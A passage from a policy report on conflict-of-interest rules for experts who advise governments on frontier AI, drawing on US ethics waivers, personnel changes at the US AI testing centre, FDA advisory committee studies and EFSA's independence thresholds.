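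Committees of representatives are not always balanced either. People with industry ties dominate many of them, according to *Twisted Advice*, a report by CSPI, a consumer group that campaigns against such ties. CSPI wanted Congress to bar special government employees with waivers from voting, which would have made their role similar to that of hearing experts. A 2008 bill to tighten the Act passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

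The balance requirement is also hard to enforce. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, a consumer group challenged the membership of a food safety committee. One appeals judge argued in 1989 that Congress wanted people directly affected by a committee's work to have some representation on it, and that courts could apply this standard. The judges disagreed about whether courts could enforce the requirement at all, and the challenge failed.

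On a committee that advises on frontier AI, a few members can know far more than the rest even when the committee's interests are balanced. If two of its ten members work for providers and only those two have seen an unreleased model, the other eight can outvote them but cannot check what they say about the model.

### The criminal law and its waivers

Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for officials, including special government employees, to take a substantial part in a matter that affects their own financial interests. The ban also covers the interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner, an organisation that the official works for or helps to direct, and a prospective employer with whom the official is negotiating. The European declaration form has no specific question about job negotiations. Section 208 does not cover opinions, friendships or the mere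 hope of a job.

Officials can avoid the ban by selling the interest, recusing themselves, or using one of the exceptions that the Office of Government Ethics explained in the Federal Register (1996).

| Exception | Who it can cover | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Section 208(b)(1) | Any one official | The interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the official's integrity |
| Section 208(b)(2) | Everyone with a certain kind of interest | The interest is too remote or inconsequential to matter |
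| Section 208(b)(3) | A special government employee on an advisory committee | The need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict |

The third test is the most relevant to the shortage of experts. Under *18 USC 208*, the appointing official must certify the need for the expert in writing after reviewing the expert's financial disclosure report. The Food and Drug Administration has relied on waivers to fill its drug committees.

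Need is only one factor that officials may consider when deciding whether to grant a (b)(1) waiver. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they should also look at how much discretion the person seeking the waiver has, and they may consider whether changing that person's duties would reduce reasonable doubts about their integrity. Another factor is the size of the holding relative to the person's total assets, which favours the rich. Suppose an engineer and an investor each own $2 million of shares in a provider. The shares make up 80% of the engineer's $2.5 million in assets, but only 0.5% of the investor's $400 million. The investor would find it easier to get a waiver, although a fall in the share price would cost them both the same amount. This is partly reasonable because the investor would hardly notice the loss, but the engineer is more likely to know how the provider tests its models.

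### Chief executives on the Homeland Security board

The Department of Homeland Security took the balanced approach in April 2024, when it appointed a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company sat on it alongside civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials.

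That November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, for dividing responsibility among AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and others. Chief executives were useful here because they could commit their companies to the framework. They would have been a poor choice to judge a provider's safety evidence, because they have the largest stake in the result and their staff know the technical details better. In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, ending the board after about nine months.

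### The waivers for David Sacks

President Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was an unpaid special government employee and kept working in private industry, according to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). He advised the president directly and did not need to join an advisory committee, so the government did not have to balance him with advisers who had other interests.

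Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, including at least $85 million that belonged to Sacks personally. Sacks also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

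The White House gave Sacks two waivers, one for cryptocurrency, dated 5 March 2025, and one for AI. The Times dates the AI waiver to March as well, but *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* dates it to June. The White House said that Sacks had sold or was selling most of these assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. This is the (b)(1) test, so the White House did not have to show that its need for Sacks outweighed the conflict of interest.

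The cryptocurrency waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. This cleared Sacks to work on policy for the whole industry, but not to decide matters about a single company in which he had a stake. For someone with a large portfolio, though, industry-wide policy may affect his wealth more than a decision about one company. An investor with $500,000 in each of 400 AI companies would gain $2 million from a policy that made them all 1% more valuable, but only $250,000 from a contract that made one of them 50% more valuable.

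Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and worked like a pardon in advance. Critics in the Senate said the public could not check the waiver's factual claims because Sacks's financial disclosure report was not public, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. In a 2025 letter, Senator Warren's office asked whether Sacks had stayed in his temporary role beyond the 130 days a year that special government employees may normally work.

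Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at substantial cost to himself. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the first waiver, which makes that approval less reassuring. Still, Sacks gave up a lot, and critics who ignore the sales make his conflict look worse than it was.

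In December 2025 Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. OpenAI and Google had lobbied for the order. It probably helped some companies in Sacks's portfolio, but this does not prove money influenced his advice. Someone who believes regulation holds back AI is likely to invest in AI companies and to oppose state AI laws. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed the order, said he objected more to Sacks's judgement than to his conflicts of interest.

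In Britain, Ian Hogarth gave up any later gain on his shares in companies within his remit. American officials could have offered Sacks similar terms. The government would have kept Sacks's industry experience, and he could not have profited from his own policies.

### Paul Christiano and strong opinions

In 2024 staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department, reportedly objected to appointing Paul Christiano to the agency's AI Safety Institute because of his beliefs. The Biden administration had set up the institute to test models and wanted him to work there. According to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, which relied on anonymous sources, employees feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. *Effective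 altruism* is a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good, and *longtermism* is the view that people should give great weight to effects on the distant future. Many people who hold these views worry that AI could cause human extinction.

The Commerce Department appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April, and he was highly qualified for the job. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, done pioneering work on training models with human feedback, and launched the evaluation project that is now part of METR, according to the department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called him "extremely qualified" to study chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which the institute had to do under a presidential order.

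Section 208 did not help the objectors because it concerns financial interests. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does take opinions into account, but by adding people who disagree, which works for a committee but not for a single post.

The objection had some basis. Someone convinced that AI could escape human control may spend a small budget on tests for that danger and neglect discrimination or fraud. Belonging to a movement can also make it socially harder to change one's mind. But someone convinced that these fears are exaggerated could make the opposite mistake, and nobody has found a neutral position from which to choose an expert.

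A regulator could more usefully ask whether an expert's opinion already settles the question the expert has to decide. Christiano could worry about AI in general and still find, from a test, that a particular model could not help someone build a weapon. An expert who had publicly declared a particular model dangerous would be a worse choice to judge that model. Publishing test methods helps in both cases, because scientists with other opinions can repeat the work. If a movement also pays an expert's salary or research costs, the regulator can treat this like any other financial tie.

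Christiano stayed through the change of administration, and in mid-2026 the institute's successor was still widely thought to have some of Washington's strongest technical talent, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His appointment evidently did not ruin the institute's reputation, though we can infer little from this about his objectivity.

A more conventional conflict arose later, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business. The foundation's announcement describes his job at the government's testing centre as current. While he holds both roles, section 208 treats the foundation's financial interests as his own, so he must either get a waiver or stay out of matters that affect them. A regulator could defend this arrangement if he worked only on other companies'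 models, but OpenAI is one of the few companies the centre most needs to understand.

### Removed after four days

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left. NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. An office with that role has reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, even if none of its staff have financial conflicts.

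In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to lead the centre. Burns lasted four days, according to Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to the department about the centre. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal battle with the administration over military uses of its models. But the department said it changed its mind while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

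The government had a real conflict of interest to manage, because Burns had worked at Anthropic since December 2024 and might have owned shares in the company. But there were milder ways to manage it. He could have sold any shares, and under American ethics rules new officials are already supposed to stay out of cases involving a recent employer for a year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Recusal from Anthropic's cases would have been inconvenient for the director of a centre that works with only a handful of providers, but he could still have overseen tests of models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

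If the Post's account is right, the administration objected to one particular company. The European rule applies equally to all providers, and would have let Burns apply for the Scientific Panel as soon as he left Anthropic. A government that excludes people from companies it dislikes gives experts a reason to avoid offending it, which makes them less independent.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He had few obvious ties to AI providers, but also no known experience working at one. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

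In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST still posted an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, produced jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. But when reviews go unpublished, outsiders lose the best check on whether the centre is too lenient with industry or too obedient to the White House.

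### Who advises the government in late 2026

The White House is taking more control of advice on frontier models. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" with three other officials. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the force has no statutory authority. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). Consulting people one at a time does not normally trigger the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so although this list resembles a balanced committee, nobody has to balance the groups' influence or publish what they say.

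The testing centre has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Three of its senior officials were to report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

| Source of advice | Position | Main ethics rules |
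|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the Super Intelligence Force | Federal officials | Section 208 |
| Staff of the testing centre | Federal employees | Section 208 |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which is writing a report on AI risks | An advisory committee | Balance requirement; section 208 for special government employees |
| Companies and groups that the Force consults | Outsiders who speak for themselves | No check for conflicts |
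| Business leaders whom the president listens to informally | No official role | None |

The last row may matter most, because ethics rules for official posts cannot do much about people who have influence without holding one. Earlier in 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, by then a former adviser on AI, senior officials and several business leaders. The testing centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence.

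Critics of the centre's move towards the White House fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others think the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money, and both could happen. American law seeks to protect advisory committees from undue influence by the "appointing authority", but the testing centre is part of the government and has no such protection.

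### Cooperation without much influence

The American approach has worked best at winning companies' cooperation. Under Kelly, the AI Safety Institute got OpenAI and Anthropic to let it test models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In May 2026 the centre added testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Fall said that working with industry helped it "scale our work in the public interest", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Strict rules on staff might not have prevented these agreements, however, since companies cooperate with METR, which takes no money from them.

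Speed is another advantage. The White House issued Sacks's first waiver six weeks after Trump took office, while the European Commission took eight and a half months after applications closed to choose its panel. But an administration that can appoint advisers quickly can usually remove them quickly too, as happened to Burns. Members of the European panel have a fixed term, and the Commission can dismiss them only on limited grounds.

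The evidence that the approach gives the government current knowledge is weaker. Sacks knew the industry as an investor, and the chief executives on the Homeland Security board knew it as managers. Christiano and Burns had the technical knowledge that is hardest to find, but colleagues reportedly resisted Christiano and the White House reportedly removed Burns. The government therefore tolerated Sacks's investments, the clearer conflict, more than the past job of a researcher who knew more about frontier models.

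The centre's weakness probably has more to do with money, staff numbers and political support than with ethics rules. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on three recent models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found, according to Transformer. Both institutes hire people from providers and neither can force a company to cooperate, so these factors are unlikely to explain the difference.

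### Proposals for independent checks

Congress has considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's role into law, raise its budget to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST, according to Transformer. A permanent role would make it harder for a hostile administration to sideline the centre, but would not prevent the dismissal of its director.

The draft Great American AI Act, from a Republican and a Democratic member of the House, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million and have the centre license *independent verification organisations* to audit frontier models. Providers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft has stalled, largely because most Democrats dislike its limits on state AI laws. In California, a 2025 bill called SB 813 proposed a similar system, in which the attorney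 general could approve private bodies to certify AI models. The attorney general could also withdraw approval from any body that lost its independence from the industry.

The White House is considering a different arrangement. It has an accord with six frontier developers, and Clayton may let industry leaders set up a *self-regulatory organisation* to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could recruit from the providers' own staff, so it would not lack expertise. But its members would fund it and have to follow its standards, which would give them a strong incentive to keep those standards easy to meet.

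Licensed auditors would be more independent, although the provider would still choose and pay them. Much would depend on how the centre defined "independent". For example, a 15% cap on income from any one client would rule out a firm that audited only the six developers in the accord.

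## Drug advisory committees in the United States: did ties change votes, and did strict rules empty seats?

AI advisory panels are too new to show whether members' ties to companies change their advice. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose committees of outside experts have voted on drugs in public for decades. Members tied only to the company whose drug was under review were somewhat more likely to vote for it, but members who also had ties to its competitors showed no clear bias. Committees probably lost some expertise when Congress restricted members with conflicts of interest in 2007, but it is less clear that the restrictions caused a shortage of members.

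### How the committees work

A company (the *sponsor*) that wants to sell a new drug gives its trial data to the FDA. The agency's scientists review the data, and in difficult cases the agency may consult one of its roughly 30 advisory committees. Members hear from the sponsor, FDA staff and the public, then discuss the evidence and often vote, for instance on whether to recommend approval. The FDA makes the final decision.

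Before each meeting, members declare any related shares, jobs, contracts and grants. The FDA relies on what they declare and does not check other sources, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). If the FDA finds a conflict, it either keeps the member out or grants a waiver under the general federal rules.

Specialists in a type of drug often have company ties because drug companies and the FDA want the same people. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, a study that the FDA commissioned, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) call this the "shared pool dilemma", a term they take from earlier researchers. Companies hire leading doctors to run trials, give talks and advise on products, and university research increasingly relies on company money. A cancer specialist may know a new drug's side effects first-hand because its maker paid her to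 test it.

### Whether members with ties voted differently

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict. Members stayed out of a meeting because of a conflict in only about 1% of cases.

For meetings where members disagreed about a drug, the researchers compared members with and without conflicts at the same meeting. Those with a conflict involving any affected company were 10% more likely to vote for the drug. If 60% of unconflicted members voted yes, for example, about 66% of conflicted members did. The 10% figure measures individual votes, although Lurie and colleagues describe it as a greater likelihood that the whole meeting would favour the drug.

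They also recalculated the results without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4, but the majority position never changed. The figure of 31 overstates the bias because many of the votes were unanimous. If three of twelve members have conflicts and the vote is 12–0, removing them makes it 9–0, which counts as a less favourable margin even though everybody agreed. But the recalculation cannot show whether conflicted members persuaded their colleagues before the vote.

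Conflicts do seem to have mattered at a 2005 meeting outside the study, where the committee considered three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted advisers, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. But this meeting became famous because of its result, so it is a poor guide to how often ties decide a vote.

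The study found that members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the sponsor's drug, which is hard to explain by money alone because a competitor would usually prefer the drug to fail. Members with ties to the sponsor were not measurably more likely to support it, but the researchers had only 11 suitable meetings for that comparison. They suggest that ties to any drug company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

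### Ties to one company and ties to several

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed a far larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, and compared each group with members who had no ties.

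She reported odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a member who is equally likely to vote either way has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to 1.49, or a 60% chance of a yes. The last column of the table applies this calculation to each group.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Chance of a yes if a member without ties would have a 50% chance |
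|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (could easily be chance) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Members with ties only to competitors also showed no detectable bias, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), whose journal published the study. This conflicts with the earlier finding on competitors, but Pham-Kanter's result is more reliable because her sample was much larger.

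Ties to more companies might make less difference for several reasons. Someone who consults for four companies risks less by offending one of them, and may also lose work from the others if she helps the sponsor. Companies may also compete for experts known for good judgement. But the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 is modest, and the second figure does not rule out a small bias. The result for advisory boards is much more striking. According to AJMC, a medical news outlet, Pham-Kanter (who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter) concluded that conflicts can matter a great deal but that regulators must look at the kind of tie.

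### Why the link may not be bias

None of this research shows that ties caused the votes. Comparing people at the same meeting removes differences between drugs, but the people may still differ in ways other than their ties. A company is likely to invite doctors who already admire its drug onto its advisory board, and they might have voted yes even if it had never paid them. Specialty could matter too, because a doctor who treats dying patients may accept more risk than a statistician would and is also more likely to have worked with drug companies.

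The effect of ties on votes could also be larger than the studies suggest. The FDA kept some members with serious conflicts out of meetings, so researchers never saw how they would have voted. A regulator with no such screening might see more bias.

It is also hard to know which votes were right. A member with ties who votes yes may be biased, or may understand the drug better than colleagues do. Members with more expertise may be more likely to have ties, so Kyle and Camara gathered data on members' degrees, fields and scientific work for *Experts and Financial Ties*.

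Joseph Golec and James Cooper used the FDA's decisions as a benchmark for committee votes. Committees with conflicted members backed 70.0% of drugs and the FDA approved 75.2%, while committees without them backed 69.1% and the FDA approved 71.1%, according to Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*. This is weak evidence that conflicts are harmless. Gaffney notes that the researchers did not check whether the committees and the FDA approved the same drugs, or whether any proved unsafe later. The FDA also takes committee votes into account, so its decisions are not an independent benchmark.

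Golec's work has also drawn an objection about conflicts of interest. Zuckerman notes in *FDA Panels* that the institute behind a related report by Golec got its funding from a former drug company chief executive.

The definition of a conflict can reverse the result. Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader definition were less likely to. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies, calls the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence on members of the public who speak at meetings is much more consistent. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony,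 though companies sometimes recruit these speakers and pay for their travel.

### Payments after the vote

Declarations made before a meeting cannot include money that arrives later. Piller (2018), in *Hidden Conflicts?*, traced payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 from the makers of those drugs or from competing companies, according to The Hospitalist's *Conflicts of interest among FDA advisers*. Seven received more than $1 million. The totals include research funding, consulting fees and travel.

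These payments do not show that companies rewarded favourable votes, since companies would want to hire the leading specialists anyway. A better test would compare the later income of members who voted yes and members who voted no. But an adviser who knows that such payments are common has a reason to avoid offending the industry, even if nobody has offered her anything. A cooling-off period after service would address that incentive directly, which a stricter declaration form would not do.

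### The cap on waivers

In 2007 Congress capped waivers and set the cap to fall each year, from 95% in fiscal 2008 to 75% in fiscal 2012, according to GAO. These are presumably percentages of the rate at which the FDA had granted waivers before the law, not of all places at meetings, because the FDA put its 2012 cap at 11.5%, according to Policy and Medicine's *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012). The earlier rate would have been about 15%. The law also required the agency to look for members at universities, professional societies and patient groups, according to the text published by GPO, the government's printer.

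The FDA struggled to fill its committees under these rules. Vacancy rates reached 24% in fiscal 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* called recruitment a persistent challenge, especially since the 2007 law, although the agency had reduced the number of vacancies. Some feared empty seats would delay drug approvals, and Congress removed the cap in 2012.

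In a report described by Medical Xpress (2013), Susan Wood and Jillian Mador criticised the removal, which had been a top priority for the drug industry. Some earlier evidence also suggested that the FDA could find unconflicted members if it tried. Lurie and colleagues found that 7 of 16 committees had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. But the rates ranged from 10% on the reproductive drugs committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee, so finding such members may be easier in some fields than in others.

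Slow paperwork and low pay can also leave seats empty, and a high vacancy rate in 2012 proves little without a comparable figure from before the law. The FDA's use of waivers after 2012 suggests that the cap was not the main obstacle. In the ten years to fiscal 2024, the agency never granted waivers to more than about 4% of participants, roughly a third of what the old cap would have allowed. It may have found enough people without conflicts, or it may have preferred to leave seats empty rather than risk bad publicity.

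Conflicts remain concentrated in certain fields. Cancer stands out in GAO's figures for 17 drug committees, which cover June 2018 to the end of fiscal 2024 and exclude meetings on opioids.

| Committee | Invitations to members | Stayed out because of a conflict | Took part with a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |
| The other 16 committees together | 1,893 | 66 (3.5%) | 27 (1.4%) |

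The cancer committee received almost half of the waivers. These figures also leave out experts the agency never invited because it already knew about their conflicts.

Even when the average is low, a particular meeting can have a serious gap. Before the cap existed, no cardiologist was present when one committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. A waiver for that cardiologist could have been more useful than several waivers for experts the FDA could easily replace.

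### Whether conflicted members knew more

Ackerley and colleagues compared the qualifications of 124 regular committee members. They gave each member a score between 0 and 1 that combined publications, years of experience and an index of how often other scientists cite the member's work. Members with waivers averaged 0.40, and those without averaged 0.31.

The score measures general standing rather than knowledge of a particular drug. A famous professor may know less about a drug than an unknown doctor who has prescribed it for years. The result also suited the FDA, which paid for the study and worried about losing its best experts.

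The researchers then looked for replacements for 17 members with waivers. They found 70 candidates who were at least as well qualified as the average member with a waiver, but many would probably have needed waivers too, and nobody asked whether they were willing to serve. The researchers called a conflict-free panel "speculative". That seems fair, although about four candidates per seat does not suggest a severe shortage.

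They also found that the median conflict was worth $14,500, and that the value of a member's conflict had almost no relationship to the member's expertise. This suggests that a regulator could exclude people with the largest conflicts without lowering the average expertise of those who remain.

Cooper and Golec found that after the 2007 law, as conflicted members became rarer, average expertise fell sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what the law's supporters would have expected. One possible explanation is that the most knowledgeable members had been better at spotting weak evidence. But other things changed over those years, including the drugs under review, so the law may not have caused all of the increase in votes for approval.

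### Fewer meetings, then new rules

While Congress and the FDA argued about who should sit on committees, the agency began to consult them less. The FDA held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 8 in 2021, according to AJMC. Committees reviewed about half of new drugs in 2010 but 6% in 2021. The reasons are unclear, but the decline was steepest after Congress removed the cap, so the cap is unlikely to have caused it.

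The drop matters because the FDA usually agrees with its advisers. When they disagreed between 2010 and 2021, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval, according to Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. An agency that dislikes independent advice can ask for less of it, and no rule about members' ties will prevent that.

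In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that company employees would no longer serve as official committee members unless the law required it. Makary said that the evaluation of new products "should be independent", according to the FDA. The change was limited because industry members already had no vote, and a 1997 law requires an industry member on most of the committees that have one, as pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* points out. The change did not affect experts with consulting contracts, who do vote.

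That year the FDA also got outside advice from five "expert panels", which it says are not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In 2019 the agency withdrew its guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts on its ordinary committees, and in March 2026 GAO found that it had still not published a replacement.

By July 2026, committees were again voting on individual products, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. One considered whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel included people who promote these products (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). A rule aimed at drug company employees did little to exclude people who had built a following by recommending the drugs. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts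 of interest, according to RAPS. The panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

The agency is still looking for members, and in September it began a nationwide search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill current and expected vacancies (FDA, 2026). But its leadership keeps changing, and Sara Brenner returned as acting commissioner in December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

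Members who represent patients and consumers can have conflicts too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one such representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had received money from the sponsor. The FDA's form covers such ties in a short section headed "Other Involvements", which members could easily overlook. AI regulators that appoint people from civil society could ask them directly who funds their organisations.

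### What carries over to AI

The finding about advisory boards probably applies to AI. An AI provider can choose sympathetic experts for its board just as a drug company can, and the members get to know the provider's staff and plans. A regulator has good reason to keep them out of decisions about that provider, whether serving on the board changes their views or only attracts people who already agree with it.

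The finding about ties to several companies applies only partly to AI panels. An FDA committee typically votes on one company's drug, so a member's other clients may have opposing interests. The same would be true if the European panel discussed an alert about a single provider. An evaluator who earned a quarter of her income from each of four providers could criticise one of them at less risk than an evaluator with a single client. But if the panel were advising on how long every provider must test its models, all four clients might prefer a shorter period, and her ties to them would add to the conflict instead of balancing it. The EU's ban on contracts does not distinguish between these situations.

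Strict rules would probably deprive an AI regulator of more knowledge than they would the FDA. A sponsor must hand over its trial data to get a drug approved, so a professor with no company ties can read much the same evidence as a company consultant. Specialists also work at hundreds of hospitals and universities. Frontier providers are few and hold the models themselves, so a search like the one for the 17 FDA members might find many people with the right skills but very few with the right experience. Legal powers to order access to the models would narrow this gap.

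Evidence about drug company shares is a poor guide for AI. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings had little or no measurable effect on the share prices of affected companies. A member with a small holding in a large drug company, which may sell dozens of products, therefore had little to gain from a vote. A frontier AI provider, however, may depend on one family of models, and a former employee may have most of her wealth in its shares.

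An AI panel would also need many years of its own votes to detect this kind of bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% support, researchers would need nearly 400 votes from members with ties and as many from members without, even if every vote were independent. A panel that had six members with ties would need more than 60 decisions to collect that many votes from them. Several panels could reach that number sooner by pooling their records, but only if they published how each member voted, as the FDA does in its transcripts.

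## European food and medicines agencies and the US environment agency: where to draw the line

Most independence rules keep out a company's own employees. It is harder to decide on weaker ties, such as a research grant, a consultancy for a rival or a job at a hospital that makes a few medicines. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses fixed thresholds to settle many of these cases. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had to tighten its rules after the EU's highest court ruled on experts who worked on rival drugs. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its grants from advising it but set no new limits on industry ties. A court later struck down the ban.

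### The food authority's thresholds

EFSA's experts assess products that companies want to sell, such as food additives and pesticides. Under rules that EFSA (2025) adopted in March, nobody can serve as an expert while working for the food industry or owning shares in a company that EFSA's opinions affect. Experts may still invest in funds they don't control.

Most other ties disqualify an expert only from groups whose work overlaps with them. A scientist who advises a maker of sweeteners cannot join a working group on sweeteners, but could join one on animal diseases. However, if the consultancy provides more than 25% of her yearly earnings, EFSA treats it as employment, which bars her from every group. If she earns €100,000 a year, €30,000 from the sweetener company would be enough to exclude her from all of them.

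EFSA makes experts wait two years to join a group after a job in the food industry or a consultancy on the group's subject. Former industry employees must wait another three years to chair one. Experts who own shares can join as soon as they sell them. The difference makes sense because a sale ends the financial interest at once, whereas loyalty to former colleagues can outlast a job. EFSA waives the wait for people who help to review pesticides and now work for a public body, unless the file comes from a company they recently worked for or advised.

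The rule on research funding is the most precise. An expert cannot join a group if more than 25% of her research money on the group's subject came from private sources in the past two years. The calculation includes money her institution received for her benefit and her close family's research money. In EFSA's example, an expert has €1 million in research funds, and the 25% limit applies only to the €200,000 that is for research on the group's subject.

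| Private money within the €200,000 | Share of relevant funds | Share of all funds | Can she join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | 20% | 4% | Yes |
| €60,000 | 30% | 6% | No |

Counting only relevant funds stops an expert from offsetting a company's grant with a large public grant for something else, but she can still offset it with more public money for the same subject. If the expert with €60,000 of private money won another €40,000 of public money for that subject, the private share would fall to 25% and she could join, although the company would be paying her laboratory as much as before. The rule also ignores the size of the grant, so a laboratory with €8 million for the subject could take €2 million of it from industry.

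A similar threshold would help the EU's AI Office treat professors with provider funding consistently, since officials now decide each case separately. The threshold would have to count free computing time, which EFSA's definition of "financial support" may not cover. A professor who gets €30,000 of her €200,000 AI safety research budget from a provider receives 15% of her funding from it. If the provider also gives her computing time worth €100,000, its share rises to 43%.

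EFSA is much less strict about public money. It does not count research or teaching at a public institution as a conflict, nor any assignment from EFSA. Experts may not review their own papers, but they may review opinions that EFSA's groups adopted, even ones they helped write. This is convenient for an agency that regularly updates its opinions, but a scientist can be as reluctant to admit a mistake in an official opinion as in a journal article.

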